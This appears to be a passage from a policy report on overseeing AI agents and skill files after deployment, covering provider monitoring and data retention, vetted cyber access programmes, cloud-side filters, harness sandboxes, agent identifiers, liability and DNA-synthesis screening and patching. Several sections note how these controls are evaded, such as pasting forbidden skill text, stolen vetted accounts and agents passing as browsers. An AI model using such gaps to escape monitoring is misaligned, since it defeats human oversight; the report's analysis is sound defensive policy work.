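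Users lose some privacy when a provider monitors them, because the provider has to keep whatever it wants to examine later. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all their traffic for 30 days, even for customers with earlier zero-retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic also applied the rule to zero-retention customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. A company's skill files may describe confidential procedures, and the stored traffic would include the text of those files.

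After corporate customers objected, Anthropic began to back away from its data retention requirement in September 2026. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that a new system of safeguards would eventually give these customers the privacy protections of zero retention. Customers can therefore get a provider to monitor less than it wants to, at least while rivals offer better terms.

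### Vetted access for sensitive work

The same security skill can serve a defender and a criminal, so a provider may learn more by checking the user than by checking the file. The provider blocks sensitive requests by default and lifts the block for people who have shown who they are and why they need access. Fable 5, for example, may pass questions about hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Forrester cites Anthropic's figure that this happens in under 5% of sessions. Approved biology researchers could apply to use the less restricted Mythos 5.

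Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for security work. Applicants identify themselves and their organisation, describe their work and attest to certain security controls. Independent researchers can get access only for defensive work, not for simulated attacks. Anthropic normally keeps the data of everyone in the programme so it can look for misuse.

OpenAI's counterpart, Trusted Access for Cyber, checks a government identity document and the customer's background, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also requires individual members to log in with a physical security key. This makes sense because anyone who takes over a vetted account gets its privileges.

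These programmes solve part of the problem with files marked "for authorised testing only", since the provider no longer has to take the author's word for who is using them. But a user who proves their identity may still lack permission to test a particular computer. A provider could also ask for proof of permission, for instance by having users place a code on the website they want to test. This check would not work for widely used software, which anyone can download and search for flaws.

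Vetting also affects competition among users. *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, April 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while only about 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A short list is easier to check, but it gives large, well-connected organisations better tools than small companies or volunteer open-source maintainers can get. Wider identity checks can also shut out legitimate users. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that developers would need photo identification from a permitted country.

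### The cloud company

A cloud company can see a lot when it runs a model for its customers. As of May 2026, Google kept prompts and responses for 60 days when customers used certain powerful models on its cloud, including Claude Mythos, regardless of what the model's developer did. Ansari adds that Google ran its own filter for images of child abuse on top of Anthropic's, so a request had to pass both.

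The same arrangement can cover open-weight models that a cloud company hosts. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals that a developer trained into the weights, but not a separate filter that the cloud company runs on the output. The company can also limit an account's use or suspend the account.

A cloud provider sees much less when it only rents out machines and the customer runs the model. Goemans and colleagues discuss three options for cloud providers and say that each faces serious obstacles. Identifying customers may conflict with privacy rules. Examining what customers run may require better ways to analyse data while it stays encrypted or isolated, and may not be legal or affordable at the necessary scale. Watching for unusual amounts of computation works only if misuse needs more computation than ordinary work.

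They consider these methods most promising in combination, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a cloud company handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier catches 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand, giving 90 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Now suppose the company investigates only flagged sessions that also use an unusually large amount of computation, as 80% of the malicious ones and 1% of the harmless ones do. It is left with 72 real alarms and about 100 false ones.

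Skill files weaken the second signal because they can improve an agent's results without raising its token use, in which case the combined method would discard a correct alarm.

Rules for cloud companies could borrow from anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Ansari regards these as the closest existing precedent for overseeing AI in use, but notes that the system took thirty years to build and limits evasion only because countries coordinate. Requests to an AI model also reveal more than payments do, and Ansari compares checking them to communications surveillance.

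A strict rule in one country would send some customers to clouds in another, and smaller cloud companies would struggle more with the cost of monitoring. Some networks avoid a central cloud by splitting a model's work among many people's machines. But overseeing use may be the only practical option for countries without frontier developers.

### The firm that builds the product

A firm that turns a model into a product chooses the harness, tools and built-in skill files, and decides whether users may add their own. It is often the only company that can test the whole scaffold before customers get it. Goemans and colleagues suggest that these system providers take on some responsibility for safety when their product is much more capable than the base model. They single out products for coding, cybersecurity and AI research.

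Most AI products do not need this treatment, because a language tutor or legal assistant rarely makes a model more dangerous. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that finding the relevant firms among so many is hard. A paired test could help by comparing a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities with and without a firm's harness and skills. If they raised the score from 30% to 55%, for example, the firm would have to add safeguards. Running 40 tasks three times in each condition would take 240 runs, which a large software company could easily afford but a two-person start-up might not.

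The test would cover only what the firm shipped. A customer can install another skill file afterward, and a hobbyist who publishes a harness for free may not know about the rule.

The firm can reduce this risk by limiting what an agent can do, whatever its instructions. Many vendors support permission rules and sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict an agent's access to files and networks. If a sandbox has no internet connection, an agent inside it cannot send stolen data to an outside server, even if a skill file includes instructions to do so.

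Ansari lists skill files themselves among the ways to set rules for agents, since a company can write its policies into them. These written policies are useful guidance but a weak safeguard, because the agent may ignore part of the text, as GPT-4o often did in *SIGIL*, and another file may contradict it. A company that wants to rule out an action should have the harness block it.

### The organisation that uses the agent

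An employer can decide which skill files its agents may load. Suppose the river office wants everyone to use its approved cleaning procedure. An administrator could control this in four steps:

1. Test the folder and record a hash of every file.
2. Put the approved version in a place that staff can read but not change.
3. Set the harness to load skills only from there, and only if the hashes match.
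4. Log which skill the agent used for each job.

Anthropic already lets administrators on its business plans provide skills to all their users. This makes approved skills convenient but does not by itself block others. An employee can paste the text of a forbidden file into an ordinary request, where file checks will not find it, or use a private laptop. Limits on the agent's tools and data would still apply to pasted text, so they matter more than the list of approved skills.

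The logs also record how employees work, which may lead to disputes about surveillance. If administrators save time by approving only files from large publishers, small publishers will have trouble finding users for useful skills.

The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A manager who adds a skill file for a purpose the provider never intended may break the duty to follow instructions without noticing.

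Agent identifiers would extend accountability beyond the organisation. Goemans and colleagues include unique IDs among measures for tracing an agent's actions. An agent contacting a bank or website would present a signed ID linking it to whoever was responsible for it. The ID could also include hashes of the agent's skill files, so an investigator could later work out which instructions the agent had followed.

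Anthropic and Google already sign parts of their models' reasoning so that they can detect changes when a harness sends it back. Ansari notes that outsiders cannot yet use these signatures to verify where an action came from.

Agent IDs would help with honest agents that make mistakes, but an attacker would leave the ID out or steal one. A website could refuse agents without IDs, but many agents can pass for a person using a browser. Permanent IDs would also let companies track users across sites, and a few large firms could shut out competitors if websites accepted only their IDs.

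### Rules for whole companies, and liability

A regulator can oversee a company's general conduct as well as its individual models and products. It might require a safety team, protected channels for staff to report concerns, and a review before the company releases a powerful new scaffold. California and New York already do this in part, because the main duties in their laws depend on a developer's revenue. A company-level rule could cover an important skill file even if the company had not trained a new model.

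Goemans and colleagues see three weaknesses in this approach. It does little about open-weight models or loosely organised projects, licences may protect established companies from new competitors, and companies may fill in the forms without becoming safer.

Liability applies only after harm has happened, but the prospect of paying compensation gives companies a reason to prevent it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a business and does not treat information as a product, so someone who posts a SKILL.md for free would probably not be liable under it.

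When a skill file contributes to harm, a court may have trouble dividing responsibility among the file's author, the model provider, the maker of the harness and the user. Courts can do little if the author is anonymous or the user has no money. Heavy liability could also make companies hide their mistakes. Aviation avoids some of this concealment by separating incident reporting from blame, and Ansari suggests that AI regulators learn from it.

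### Protecting the target

Many attacks require a step where oversight can act, whatever model or instructions the attacker uses. For instance, someone who wants to make a virus from a digital sequence needs the physical DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A skill file cannot remove these checks, although it might advise someone on how to avoid them.

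Goemans and colleagues report that the US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers with strong screening. This gives suppliers a reason to screen, but other buyers can still use suppliers that don't. Screening also works less well for harmful sequences that don't resemble known ones. It can reveal unpublished research to the supplier, and suppliers that pay for careful checks may lose business to cheaper rivals unless the law covers them all.

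In software, the equivalent is to find and fix flaws before attackers can use them. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which let a small group of organisations search critical software for flaws with Mythos Preview before models of similar ability became widely available. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic also announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software.

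A fix protects only those who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Suppose attackers need 14 days to turn a published fix into a working attack, and a hospital installs fixes after 30 days. The hospital is exposed for 16 days. If a skill file cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 29 days, and the hospital would have to install fixes within 17 days to bring it back to 16.

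Faster patching intrudes less on people's privacy than monitoring their requests, and it also protects against attackers who don't use AI. But a hasty patch can break a working system, and some old devices will never receive patches. Nor can patching protect many other targets, such as people who might believe a convincing lie.

### How ready these measures are

Ansari rated twenty mechanisms that act while a model is in use, based on how far the underlying technology has developed. Six monitor activity, seven check whether a record or claim is true, and seven limit what users and agents can do.

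| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | at least one major provider already uses the technology in its products | 15 |
| Near-term | the technology exists but needs two to three years of further work | 2 |
| Requires research | important parts are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | nobody has put the idea into practice | 1 |

The fifteen deployable measures include customer identification, output filters, usage limits and sandboxes. A measure can count as deployable even if a regulator could not rely on it. For example, reports on a model's capabilities count, although companies write them themselves and outsiders cannot verify them.

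Ansari therefore also judged whether each mechanism would work against different adversaries. The table shows how many of the twenty were adequate against a user of someone else's service and against the deployer who runs it.

| Adversary | Few resources | Moderate resources | State-level resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |

A state that runs a model in its own data centre controls the logs and filters, and can switch them off. Ansari still gives partial credit in this case to signed tool calls, usage limits, and hardware that proves which program it ran. The credit for usage limits seems generous, because no provider can limit a copy of a model that a state runs itself.

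The ratings depend heavily on one person's judgement. A second rater checked the readiness of seven mechanisms and agreed on five, with a difference of one step on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement was 0.53 by this formula, or 0.74 in a version that penalises small disagreements less. Only seven mechanisms were rated, so changing one rating would move the second figure by about 0.13. The finding about states relies on ratings of how well the mechanisms work against adversaries. Nobody checked those ratings, though the finding is plausible without them. The evidence came from the documentation of four large companies in May 2026, which Ansari searched by keyword and did not read in full.

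Goemans and colleagues consider a wider range of measures, including rules for whole companies and protection of targets, but do not rate how ready each one is. They accept that critics may call their proposals premature or worry that a patchwork of measures would spread resources too thin, but argue that governments should prepare such measures before controls on models have clearly failed. That argument is strongest for protecting targets, because doing so is useful even if skill files turn out to matter less than expected.

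### Four situations compared

A measure that works well in one place can fail completely in another. In the table, "regulated organisation" means an organisation, such as a bank or hospital, that manages its agents on its own systems, whichever model the agents use. The other three columns assume a user who wants to avoid oversight.

| Measure | Model hosted by its developer | Open weights hosted by a cloud company | Open weights on private hardware | Agent inside a regulated organisation |
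|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage monitoring | Good view of text and actions, but may come late | Good if the cloud company runs the model, poor if it only rents out machines | None | Good, because the employer can log the agent's work |
| Vetted access and customer identification | Useful until someone steals or misuses an account | Can identify the customer, but seldom the purpose | None | Good, because the employer knows its staff |
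| Administrator control of skills | Only if the customer wants it | Only if the customer wants it | None | Good on managed machines, but staff can paste text |
| Sandboxes and action limits | Partial, because the customer often runs the tools | Partial, for the same reason | None, because the owner can remove them | Strong if staff cannot change them |
| Agent identifiers | Possible, but stolen accounts undermine them | Possible if the cloud company issues them | Easy to leave out | Useful for tracing mistakes |
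| Duties on system providers | Cover commercial products, but not home-made scaffolds | Cover commercial products, but not home-made scaffolds | Almost none | Useful, because the buyer can demand test results |
| Regulation of whole companies | Covers large developers | Could cover the cloud company | None for individuals | Strong, because a regulator already supervises it |
| Liability | Partial, with a company to sue but disputed blame | Partial, with blame spread more widely | Weak unless someone identifies the user | Strong, with a known defendant |
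| Protection of targets | Works | Works | Works, and is often the main defence left | Works, and also limits accidents |
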